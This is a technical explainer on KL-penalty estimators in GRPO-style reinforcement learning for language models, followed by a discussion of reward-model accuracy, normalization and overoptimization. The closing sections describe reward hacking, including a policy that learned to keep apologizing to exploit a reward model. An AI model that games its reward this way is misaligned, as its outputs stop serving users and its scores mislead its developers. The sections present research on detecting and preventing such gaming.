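The problem is more serious when k3 is in the reward, because the effective objective adds β times forward KL instead of subtracting it. In the Canberra example, the model can raise this objective without limit by making Sydney rarer.

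A developer who trains with k3 in the loss can at least plot forward KL, the quantity that training is reducing. Schulman's post includes an estimate of it that uses the policy's own samples, r log r − (r − 1). This estimate is never negative, and in the toy example it averages 0.223, the true forward KL.

### k3 as an approximation

Liu and colleagues describe the gradient of k3 differently, as a first-order approximation to the gradient of reverse KL. The correct coefficient on ∇log π is −log r, and the coefficient from k3 is 1 − r. Near r = 1:

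−log r = (1 − r) + ½(1 − r)² + …

k3 keeps only the first term. This is compatible with Tang and Munos's result. On average the gradient is exactly that of forward KL, and close to the reference policy forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. The reading as an approximation adds a description of what happens to individual samples, which the average hides.

| Policy's probability ÷ reference's | Correct coefficient | Coefficient from k3 |
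|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 1.6 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.4 | −0.92 | −1.5 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −99 |

As the policy's probability for a response rises above the reference's, the correct pull back towards the reference keeps growing, but the pull from k3 never exceeds 1. When the policy's probability falls far below the reference's, k3 pulls far too strongly. Liu and colleagues expect the weak pull to matter late in training, because by then the policy often gives its sampled responses a higher probability than the reference does.

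The toy model shows both effects if it outputs Canberra 99% of the time. Each Canberra sample then contributes 0.005 to the gradient from k3, slightly less than the correct 0.007, while each Sydney sample contributes 48.5 instead of 3.9. The average gradient from k3 is 0.49, more than ten times the true gradient of 0.045, and 99% of it comes from the 1% of samples that are Sydney. Most small batches contain no Sydney samples, so their penalty is slightly too weak. In the few that do, the penalty is far too strong.

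Liu and colleagues also show that the variance of k3's coefficient equals the chi-squared divergence between the reference policy and the policy. This divergence is the average of (r − 1)² over the policy's samples, so rare samples with a very large r dominate it. In the toy example, it rises from 0.56 to 24 as Canberra's share grows from 80% to 99%.

One suggestion for developers who care most about stability is a penalty whose coefficient is π − π_ref, the trained model's probability minus the reference model's. This coefficient always lies between −1 and 1. The penalty comes from the squared difference between the two models' probabilities, and MiniMax-01's developers used it. It avoids sudden large updates, but it limits a different measure of distance than KL divergence.

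### Where k3 fails as a report

Large values of r also make k3 a poor number to plot. Schulman's tests used bell curves of equal width, which overlap well. A policy that has learned to avoid many of the reference policy's responses overlaps with it less.

When the model answers Canberra 99% of the time, the true reverse KL is 0.64. k3 is 0.19 for each Canberra sample and 45 for each Sydney sample, and its standard deviation is 4.5, about ten times that of k1. A batch of 100 samples has a 37% chance of containing no Sydney samples, in which case the k3 estimate is 0.19 and the k1 estimate is 0.68. In this example, k3 has a lower standard deviation than k1 only until the model answers Canberra about 90% of the time.

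In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) derive a general formula for the variance of such estimates. It implies that the best λ is the sum of the forward and reverse KL, divided by the chi-squared divergence, and that k3 has lower variance than k1 only when this best λ is above one half. For the toy model, the best λ is 0.74 at 80% Canberra and 0.09 at 99%, so λ = 1 is good near the reference policy and bad far from it.

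With continuous distributions, the estimate's variance can be infinite. Liu and colleagues show that for two normal distributions, it is infinite whenever the policy's variance is half the reference's or less. They tested a policy with a standard deviation of 0.2 against a reference with a standard deviation of 1, for which the true KL is 1.134. They drew 10,000 samples and repeated the test four times.

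| Run | Average of k1 | Average of k3 | Measured standard deviation of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.127 | 0.814 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 1.134 | 0.682 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 1.135 | 0.660 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.126 | 0.977 | 26.7 |

The average of k3 was too low in every run. The run with the smallest measured spread was the furthest from the true value, because it missed the rare samples that contribute much of the average. A developer who judged the estimates by their measured spread would therefore have put the most trust in the least accurate one.

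k3 can also be biased. Its proof of unbiasedness needs r to average 1, which fails if the reference policy gives responses that the policy never gives. Liu and colleagues' example is a policy spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a reference spread evenly between 0 and 2. Half of the reference's probability lies where the policy never samples, so r averages 0.5. The true KL is 0.69, but k3 averages 0.19. k1 is still correct.

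A language model normally gives every token some probability, so the theoretical bias doesn't arise if the software samples from the model's full distribution. It can arise if the software samples from a trimmed distribution, such as one that excludes unlikely tokens, and computes r from that distribution. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a manual page for a reinforcement learning library, warns that k3 is unbiased only if the tokens came from the distribution that the developer passes to the function as the sampling distribution. Otherwise the result is still never negative, but it doesn't estimate KL in either direction.

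Swapping the two distributions is an easy way to make this mistake. If a program samples from the toy model but inverts the ratio, the formula gives 0.13 for Canberra and 0.32 for Sydney, for an average of 0.167. A developer who saw a curve at 0.167 couldn't tell from it that the value should be 0.193, or that the curve isn't a KL divergence at all. With k1, the same mistake reverses the sign, so the developer would easily notice that the curve stays below zero.

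Amini and colleagues found these problems in GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, which they fine-tuned to write positive film reviews and compared with the original model. They used the openings of 512 reviews as prompts and sampled 4,000 continuations of each. With one sample per prompt, the KL estimate averaged 6.76 (standard deviation 0.16) for k1 and 6.28 (standard deviation 2.54) for k3. The noise in k3 came from negative reviews, which the original model wrote readily and the fine-tuned model almost never wrote. They attribute k3's low average to numerical instability in computing r. Using the best λ instead of 1 removed the bias, but the standard deviation was no lower than k1's.

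### A steadier estimate

The estimate that Amini and colleagues propose has lower variance and doesn't use r. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. k1 uses only the probability of the sampled token, but the new estimate calculates the exact KL between the policy's and the reference policy's full next-token distributions at each position, then adds up the results over the response. The only randomness left is in which earlier tokens were sampled. Replacing part of a random estimate with its exact average is called Rao-Blackwellization.

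Amini and colleagues prove that the new estimate is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than k1's, which is not guaranteed for k3. It is also never negative, because each term is a KL divergence. In the film review test it averaged 6.76, and its standard deviation of 0.11 was about a third lower than k1's. It adds little computation compared with generating the text, because the model has to compute probabilities for the whole vocabulary anyway, but the software has to keep them for both models.

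In the Canberra example there is only one choice, so this estimate always equals 0.193 and differentiating it gives exactly 0.222. This doesn't hold for longer responses, because the exact calculation at each position depends on earlier tokens that the policy sampled, and automatic differentiation doesn't account for how the parameters affect those tokens. Amini and colleagues therefore derive a separate formula for the gradient, which adds a score-function term for the earlier tokens.

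## How much does the wrong KL gradient matter in real training runs?

In experiments, training on a wrong KL gradient has had effects ranging from no visible difference to complete collapse. The outcome depends on which estimate the developers used and where they put it, how far the policy moved from the reference policy, and whether the training samples came from an older policy. Putting k3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, is one of the milder mistakes.

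### Runs close to the reference policy

Tang and Munos began with simulations of a policy that chooses among 100 answers, few enough to compute the true gradient for comparison. They first trained on the penalty alone, with four samples per step. The correct gradient steadily lowered reverse KL, and k3 in the loss lowered it more slowly. The gradient of k1 averages zero, so with k1 in the loss, noise moved the policy at random and reverse KL rose.

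They then gave each answer a random reward and trained on the reward and the penalty together. With the correct gradient, raising the number of samples per step from 4 to 64 brought the policy closer to the optimum for reverse KL. With k3 in the loss, the policy approached the optimum for forward KL instead, so larger batches couldn't bring it to the reverse KL optimum.

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They plotted reward against reverse KL to see how far the policy drifted to earn a given reward. At a β of 0.001, the policy drifted the most for the same reward with k1 in the loss, while the curves for k3 in the loss and for the correct gradient were similar. They suggest the curves were similar because the policy stayed so close to the reference that forward and reverse KL were nearly equal. They expect the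 choice could matter more in long training runs, where the policy moves much further.

### Four ways to apply the penalty

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared k1 and k3 in both the loss and the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH problems with four values of β from 0.05 to 1. The samples always came from the current policy.

| Penalty | What the average gradient does | Training |
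|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Lowers reverse KL | Stable |
| k3 in the loss | Lowers forward KL at each token | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Lowers reverse KL but raises forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

In theory, k1 in the loss gives the same results as no penalty, and in some runs it did. But training became unstable for Llama at every β except 0.1, and for Qwen at a β of 1. (The paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about Qwen at 0.1.) The likely cause is noise from k1, which adds β∇log π to the gradient. The reward term multiplies ∇log π by the advantage, which was never larger than 1 in these runs, so at a β of 1 the noise is at least as large as the learning signal.

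Shah and colleagues then compared the two stable versions, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, after 250 training steps. They used two mathematics tests and three sets of college questions in physics, chemistry and biology. At a β of 0.05, k1 in the reward did better on every test. The table shows its average advantage.

| Model | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
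| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are relative gains, so a 19% gain would raise accuracy from 40% to about 48%. Qwen gained more on science, which the models had not trained on, but Llama gained more on mathematics. The results therefore don't establish that a correct gradient mainly helps models generalize to new subjects.

They also don't show how much of the gain came from replacing forward KL with reverse KL. The same β can restrain a model more tightly under one penalty than under the other. A lower β gave higher accuracy in these runs, so the tighter penalty would give lower accuracy even if its gradient pointed in the right direction. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at equal KL, and they found little difference, though their β was 50 times smaller. Shah and colleagues found that k3 in the loss kept forward KL lower and that k1 in the reward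 made the policy's outputs less varied, but they concluded that neither effect directly explains the difference in accuracy.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the gradient matters. Putting an estimate in both the reward and the loss supplies both terms of the gradient, so even k3 has the right gradient on average. They trained Qwen this way for 150 steps at a β of 0.1. Using k3 in both places beat using it in the loss alone and gave the best science results of all the versions, though k1 in the reward was still the best on mathematics.

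### Effects on later tokens

The two stable versions also differ in how they treat a token's effect on the rest of the response. The reverse KL of a whole response is the sum of the KL at each position, averaged over responses that the policy writes. Adding up the correct gradients at each position leaves out part of the gradient for the whole response, because each token also affects which text the model has to continue.

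Suppose that a policy and its reference start half of their answers with "Well" and half with "The". After "The", the two models have identical probabilities. After "Well", the policy gives Canberra a probability of 80% and the reference gives it 50%, so the KL there is 0.193. The KL of the whole response is half as large, 0.096. If the policy started with "Well" less often, this KL would fall, and the true gradient for the logit of "Well" is 0.25 × 0.193, or 0.048. But the token-level gradient for this logit is zero, because the two models have the same probabilities for the first token.

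In general, the correct coefficient on a token's ∇log π is the sum of log(π/π_ref) over that token and all later ones. k1 in the reward gives this full sum, because the penalty for later tokens also lowers the reward for earlier ones. k2 in the loss gives only the token's own log-ratio if the software applies it to each token separately. k3 in the loss, applied the same way, doesn't match any standard divergence between whole responses. It lowers forward KL at each position, but on text written by the policy, whereas true forward KL would use text from the reference.

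Tang and Munos tested the difference through distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to minimize its reverse KL from a 70-billion-parameter one, with the two models starting far apart. Putting k3 in the loss barely reduced reverse KL, while a correct token-level gradient did reduce it. The full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster, especially with a baseline or another method of reducing noise. They reported only reverse KL, so k3 may still have lowered the forward KL that it targets.

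In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) recommend the opposite for reasoning models. They argue that sequence-level KL penalizes each token for the divergence of everything after it, which doesn't help when responses are long and rewards are reliable. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, an existing method with a sequence-level penalty, averaged 10.6% accuracy on seven question sets, while GRPO with a token-level penalty averaged 31.2%. Because WARP and GRPO are different algorithms, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

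Both results can be right. In distillation, the goal is to reduce KL, so an accurate gradient is worth some extra noise. In reasoning training, the KL term only restrains the model, and the noise that thousands of later tokens add to each token's gradient may do more harm than the missing term.

### Samples from an older policy

So far we have assumed that the samples come from the current policy. In practice, developers often generate a large batch of responses and then take several training steps on it, so after the first step the samples come from an older policy, π_old. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on one of DeepSeek's later models, adds that the software that generates responses can compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model.

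The standard correction is an importance weight, w = π/π_old. If the current policy is half as likely as the old one to produce a token, that token counts half as much. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO applies this weight to the reward term but not to the KL term, and corrects this by multiplying k3 by w.

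This also fixes the direction of the token-level gradient, even when the samples are fresh. The gradient of w is w∇log π, so the product rule gives:

∇(w × k3) = w(∇k3 + k3 ∇log π)

The first term in the brackets is the pathwise term, (1 − r)∇log π. The second is the score-function term that automatic differentiation normally leaves out, (r − 1 − log r)∇log π. Their sum is −log r ∇log π, the correct gradient of reverse KL. For fresh samples w equals 1, so the value is still k3, and a developer can use the same formula for plotting and training.

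The direction of the KL changes only if the software differentiates w. With a stop-gradient on w, the formula still corrects for the age of the samples, but its average gradient remains that of forward KL. Zhang and Ba recommend making the two corrections separately, with one factor for the direction and a constant weight for older samples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead uses stop-gradients to combine the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. It notes that the gradient of k2 is also biased on older samples, though generally less than those of k1 and k3.

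DeepSeek, which had introduced k3 in the loss, adopted the weighted version in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. *DeepSeek-V3.2* explains that when the policy is much less likely than the reference to produce a token, the gradient of k3 gives that token a "disproportionately large, unbounded" weight. The resulting noisy updates accumulate and make training unstable.

Old samples make this much worse. Suppose a token had a probability of 10% under both the reference and the policy that wrote the samples, and training has since cut it to 0.1%. Then r is 100, and the coefficient from k3 is −99. In fresh samples, the token would appear only about once in 1,000 draws, which would limit its average effect, but in the old batch it appears about once in ten. The corrected coefficient is the importance weight, 0.01, times the log-ratio, −4.61. That gives −0.046, which is about 2,000 times smaller.

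This is a good theoretical reason for the change, but DeepSeek introduced it along with several other methods for stabilizing training and published no experiment that isolates its effect. Zhang and colleagues' results have the same limitation. Their best method reached 52% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, compared with 41% for GRPO, but it also limited large importance weights differently and updated the reference policy at a different frequency.

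k1 in the loss gets worse with old samples too. Training on it lowers the log-probability of every sampled token. These pushes cancel on average only if the samples are fresh. With old samples, they drive the policy away from the one that wrote the samples.

Weighting each token separately still doesn't give the correct gradient for a whole response. That would require multiplying the weights of all its tokens, and the product varies wildly for long responses. If each weight is 1.01, the product over 1,000 tokens is about 21,000.

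Shah and colleagues tested training without a full correction. They ran generation and training at the same time, so the samples were several updates old. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, a number puzzle, at a β of 0.005. None of the four penalties has the right gradient in this setting. Even so, training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward or no penalty at all. They saw the same pattern training Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, and k1 in the reward again beat k3 in the loss on every test. A penalty with a somewhat wrong gradient can therefore be much better than no penalty.

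### Diffusion models and distillation

In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) compared k1, k2 and k3 in the loss for diffusion language models. A diffusion language model starts with a response made of blanks and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. It has no simple next-token probabilities, so they estimated the probability of the whole response instead.

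Ou and colleagues trained a model to solve Sudoku puzzles. They took eight training steps on each batch, so most steps used samples from an earlier version of the model. With k2, the model learned steadily and reached the highest reward. With k3, the reward stayed low and the gradient occasionally spiked to extreme values. With k1, the model improved at first, but its reward then fell to zero. The KL estimate also became strongly negative, as we would expect if training kept lowering the probability of the model's own samples.

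The ranking matches the theory, but the wrong gradient direction isn't the only reason k3 failed. k3 contains r, the exponential of a log-ratio, which can be large for a whole response. If the log-ratio is 10, r is about 22,000, while k2 is only 50. GRPO normally applies k3 to one token at a time, where such extreme values are less common, so this experiment probably overstates the risk for ordinary models.

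*KDRL* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is the cleanest test of gradient direction because it compared k2 and k3 one token at a time. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems while imitating a 7-billion-parameter teacher, with each estimate in the loss and fresh samples. The training rewards were similar, but k2 did 1.4% better on AIME 2024, a difference of less than half a question on a 30-question test.

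Xu and colleagues also tried putting k1 in the reward, the version that worked best for Shah and colleagues, and training collapsed early. Reward scaling may explain the conflict. Xu and colleagues used GRPO and divided each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can greatly magnify a small penalty. Shah and colleagues used a method without this division. Their penalty also kept the model near its own starting point, whereas Xu and colleagues' penalty pulled it towards a different model.

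### The case for leaving k3 in the loss

One argument for k3 in the loss is that it still pulls the policy back towards the reference, which is much of what developers want from a penalty. Shah and colleagues were surprised by how stable it was. They think it is stable because it is a proper forward KL penalty at each token.

Many developers also use a very small β or none, which shrinks any error in the gradient because β multiplies it. DeepSeek found that a weak KL penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, the run without a penalty did best. In such cases, choosing the right β matters more than choosing the right estimate. But removing the penalty isn't always safe. Zhang and Ba needed a small one to prevent collapse when they trained all of a model's parameters.

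Forward KL may also be the better penalty for some tasks. In Zhang and Ba's search experiments, the reference was a slowly updated average of the policy's recent parameters. They replaced k3 with Top-k KL, which computes the KL exactly for the 32 most likely tokens and estimates the rest from a sample.

| Penalty | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| k3 in the loss | 34.8% |
| Top-k reverse KL | 36.4% |
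| Top-k forward KL | 42.3% |
| Top-k reverse KL with an extra term that spreads probability more widely | 42.5% |

Forward KL kept the policy's outputs more varied for most of training, and reverse KL caught up only with an extra term that has a similar effect. The table also suggests that noise in the gradient was a bigger problem than the direction of the KL. With fresh samples, k3 and Top-k forward KL have the same average gradient, but Top-k is less noisy and scored 7.5 points higher. Changing to reverse KL as well as reducing the noise gained only 1.6 points.

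Zhang and colleagues tested both directions of KL with correct weights, using a recent copy of the policy as the reference. In both versions of their method, forward KL did better on AIME 2024 and reverse KL did better on AIME 2025. Shah and colleagues also cite GX-Chen and colleagues, who found that the direction affects variety less than the penalty's strength and the relative scales of the rewards and the reference probabilities do.

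These results support using forward KL as a penalty, but not using k3 to compute it. A developer who wants forward KL can use a less noisy estimate and weight old samples correctly.

### How large the effect is

The error from using k3 in the loss is nearly harmless when β is small, the samples are fresh, and the policy stays near the reference. Tang and Munos found almost no difference under these conditions. Many developers of reasoning models use a weak KL penalty or none, so the error probably matters little in a large share of real training runs.

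The wrong gradient can reduce accuracy when the penalty is stronger or the policy has further to move. Estimates of the loss range from 1.4% in Xu and colleagues' test to 19% in one of Shah and colleagues' comparisons. The smaller figure is a better guide to the effect of the gradient's direction alone, because the larger one also includes the effects on later tokens and possibly a difference in strength. Both estimates come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. In distillation, where the KL gradient is the main training signal, k3 may barely reduce reverse KL.

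Using k3 in the reward and using k1 in the loss are the mistakes most likely to break a run. Training with k3 in the loss can also become unstable if the samples are old or the software applies k3 to whole responses.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training language models, advises developers to put KL in the reward until software libraries include the weighted version of k3. This advice is reasonable for methods like the one Shah and colleagues used, but the collapse in Xu and colleagues' training shows that it isn't safe with every way of scaling rewards. Multiplying k3 by the importance weight is a smaller change, and it adds almost no computation because GRPO already computes that weight for the reward term.

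## Why can an accurate reward model be a poor training signal?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of response pairs in which it gives the better response the higher score. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. An accurate reward model can therefore train a policy very slowly. It can also reward the policy for exploiting rare errors or for improving answers that were already good.

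### What preference data leave undetermined

Most reward models learn from pairs of responses using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 as:

P = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The training loss is −log P for the response that people chose. If that response scores 1 point higher than the other, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scores 0.01 higher, P is 0.5025 and the loss is 0.69. Ranking accuracy counts both cases as correct.

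The formula contains only the difference between scores, so adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024, *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*). A score of 3 could therefore belong to the best response to one prompt and the worst response to another. The constant has no effect on ordinary policy gradients on average, for the same reason that a baseline has none, but it does affect them once a developer applies a curved function to the scores.

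The difference between two scores reflects how often people would choose one response over the other, not how much better it is. A lead of 4.6 points means that people would choose the response 99% of the time, which might be because it is far better or because it is slightly better in a way that everyone notices. If people always choose one response over the other, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so the data don't limit how large the lead can get.

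### Accurate scores that barely differ

Suppose a policy asked for Australia's capital answers "Canberra" or "Sydney" with equal probability. One reward model gives Canberra 0.51 and Sydney 0.50, and another gives them 1 and 0. Both are perfectly accurate because they rank Canberra higher. The policy gradient for Canberra's logit is p(1 − p) times the difference in reward, where p is the probability of Canberra, so the gradient is 100 times smaller with the first reward model.

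| Scores | Policy gradient at p = 0.5 | Reward variance at p = 0.5 | Steps to reach p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 | about 13,300 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | about 133 |

The last column assumes that each step adds a tenth of the exact gradient to the logit. Reward variance measures how much the scores vary among the policy's own responses to a prompt. It depends on both the reward model and the policy, and it is different from noise in the gradient.

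Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that low reward variance slows training however accurate the reward model is. The time needed to raise either the average true reward or the reward model's average score by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Earlier work had shown that the gradient shrinks with the variance. Razin and colleagues showed that the higher derivatives shrink too, so the gradient can't recover quickly during training. In the Canberra example, V falls by a factor of 10,000, which raises the minimum time about 22-fold, while the actual time rises 100-fold.

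A developer could fix the toy example by multiplying the small scores by 100. Razin and colleagues put all the reward models in their experiments on the same scale, so differences in scale can't explain their results. But rescaling doesn't help when a reward model separates good responses from terrible ones by several points, yet gives nearly equal scores to all the responses that a particular policy is likely to write. The same reward model can therefore train one policy well and another poorly.

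To test this, they fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models. A larger reward model, ArmoRM, provided the "true" reward in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset, and made a sixth by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained models, along with the sixth and ArmoRM itself.

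| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the imperfect reward models even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94. These correlations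 come from only a handful of reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation with accuracy isn't a general rule.

Accuracy still matters. In longer runs with the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but the true reward didn't rise as much because the model was inaccurate. Which reward model is best also depends on the optimization method. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

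Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some wrong scores speed up training. In the simple policies they analyzed, a response's logit changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the best response earns 1 and has a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and everything else earns −1. The mediocre response's logit then grows about 90 times as fast as the best one's, and the policy can get stuck on the mediocre response. In simulations with these rewards, wrongly scoring the mediocre response −1 made the policy move directly to the best one.

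Shang and colleagues used this idea to improve on ranking accuracy. Their measure ignores a ranking mistake if the wrongly favoured response still scores below the policy's average, because training usually makes such responses rarer anyway. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than accuracy did. But its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so a developer still can't reliably choose a reward model for training without trying it.

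### What GRPO's normalization fixes

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the difference between the two reward models in the Canberra example. In a group with one answer of each kind, one model's scores lie 0.005 above and below their average, and the other's lie 0.5 above and below. The standard deviations are also 0.005 and 0.5, so both models give advantages of +1 and −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two samples, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores.

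Tiny differences cause the same problem in larger groups. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works through an example with eight responses, seven with equal scores and one with a slightly higher score. The higher-scoring response gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same advantages as if it were the only correct answer.

This is useful if the small difference is real. But suppose one response is truly better by 0.01 and each score has an independent error with standard deviation 0.1. The reward model then scores the worse response higher 47% of the time, and normalization turns each of those mistakes into a full-sized update. Without normalization, the updates for this prompt would be small. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that, other things being equal, the minimum noise in a prompt's normalized gradient is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward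 variance.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, measured the harm when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Removing the division by the standard deviation raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on a creative writing test. In mathematics, where a program graded each answer as right or wrong, the division made little difference. This fits the explanation that the division amplifies noise, because those grades contain almost none.

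One reason to keep normalization is that it evens out the size of updates, which makes training more stable, according to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025). One compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that each prompt's influence stays in proportion to its share of the reward variance. Another is to select prompts with higher reward variance, as *MMR1* (2025) does, based on its proof that the expected improvement from a prompt has a lower bound proportional to that variance. Both avoid amplifying noise, but neither lets the model learn from prompts whose responses the reward model can't distinguish.

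### The rise and fall of the true reward

Normalization can also lead a policy to exploit errors. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes image generators that optimized for tiny, meaningless score differences that normalization had magnified. But overoptimization also happens without normalization, and researchers measured it before GRPO existed.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality, because human ratings of many thousands of responses would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and measured the policy's gold score as optimization proceeded.

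The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They described the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the policy's reverse KL from its starting point:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α reflects the gain from optimization, and β reflects how quickly errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. The reinforcement learning formula doesn't hold very close to the starting point. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL of about 6), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (a KL of about 10).

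Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked at a higher value and a larger KL, but it still eventually fell. If α stays the same in the best-of-n formula, halving β doubles the highest gold score and quadruples the KL at which it occurs. More preference data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

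Random errors alone can't explain the fall. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Selecting responses that score 2 points above average then improves true quality by 1 point on average, and selecting for even higher scores improves it further. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after the extra text has stopped helping.

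*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a case in which a reward model had learned to overrate responses that contained apologies. The policy learned to keep apologizing to get higher scores, until training collapsed. Such an error may hardly affect a reward model's measured accuracy if few test responses contain apologies, but training makes those responses common.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic design measures the gap between a proxy and its labels but not the gap between the labels and what people really want. Human raters who are swayed by confident but wrong answers would add another source of overoptimization.

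### Do penalties, ensembles or newer reward models prevent it?

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but didn't measurably raise the gold score. The penalty only kept the policy from moving as far, so they compared it to stopping training early. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. Limiting movement can still help. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward but improved the win rate. *GARDO* (2025) reports that KL penalties in image generation can prevent the worst exploitation but often slow learning and discourage exploration.

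A KL penalty gives little protection against rare, enormous errors in the reward model. Suppose one in a million of the reference policy's responses gets a score 1,000 points too high. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time would raise its average score by about 10, with a KL divergence from the reference of only about 0.08. Fu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Kwa and colleagues showing that KL penalties can fail when errors are distributed like this. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) predicts that the choice of divergence also matters most for such errors, and tests a penalty based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL.

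Another defence is an ensemble, a set of reward models whose scores the developer combines. Suppose three reward models all give one response a score of 2, and give another response 5, 3 and −2. Both responses average 2, but the disagreement about the second suggests that its high scores may be errors. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives a cautious combined score, −β log E[e^(−r/β)], where E averages over the models' scores r and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With β = 1, the first response scores 2 and the second −0.91. A very large β gives the plain average, and a very small one gives the lowest score in the ensemble. In between, the formula is close to the common rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

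No rule for combining reward models can detect an error that all of them share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models' errors average out, a policy trained on an ensemble of n models approaches the best possible true reward, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√n. Real reward models tend to share flawed preferences, which limits how much adding more can help. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles work better when their members differ from the start of pretraining and not only in the final stage of training, but even these ensembles don't eliminate reward hacking.

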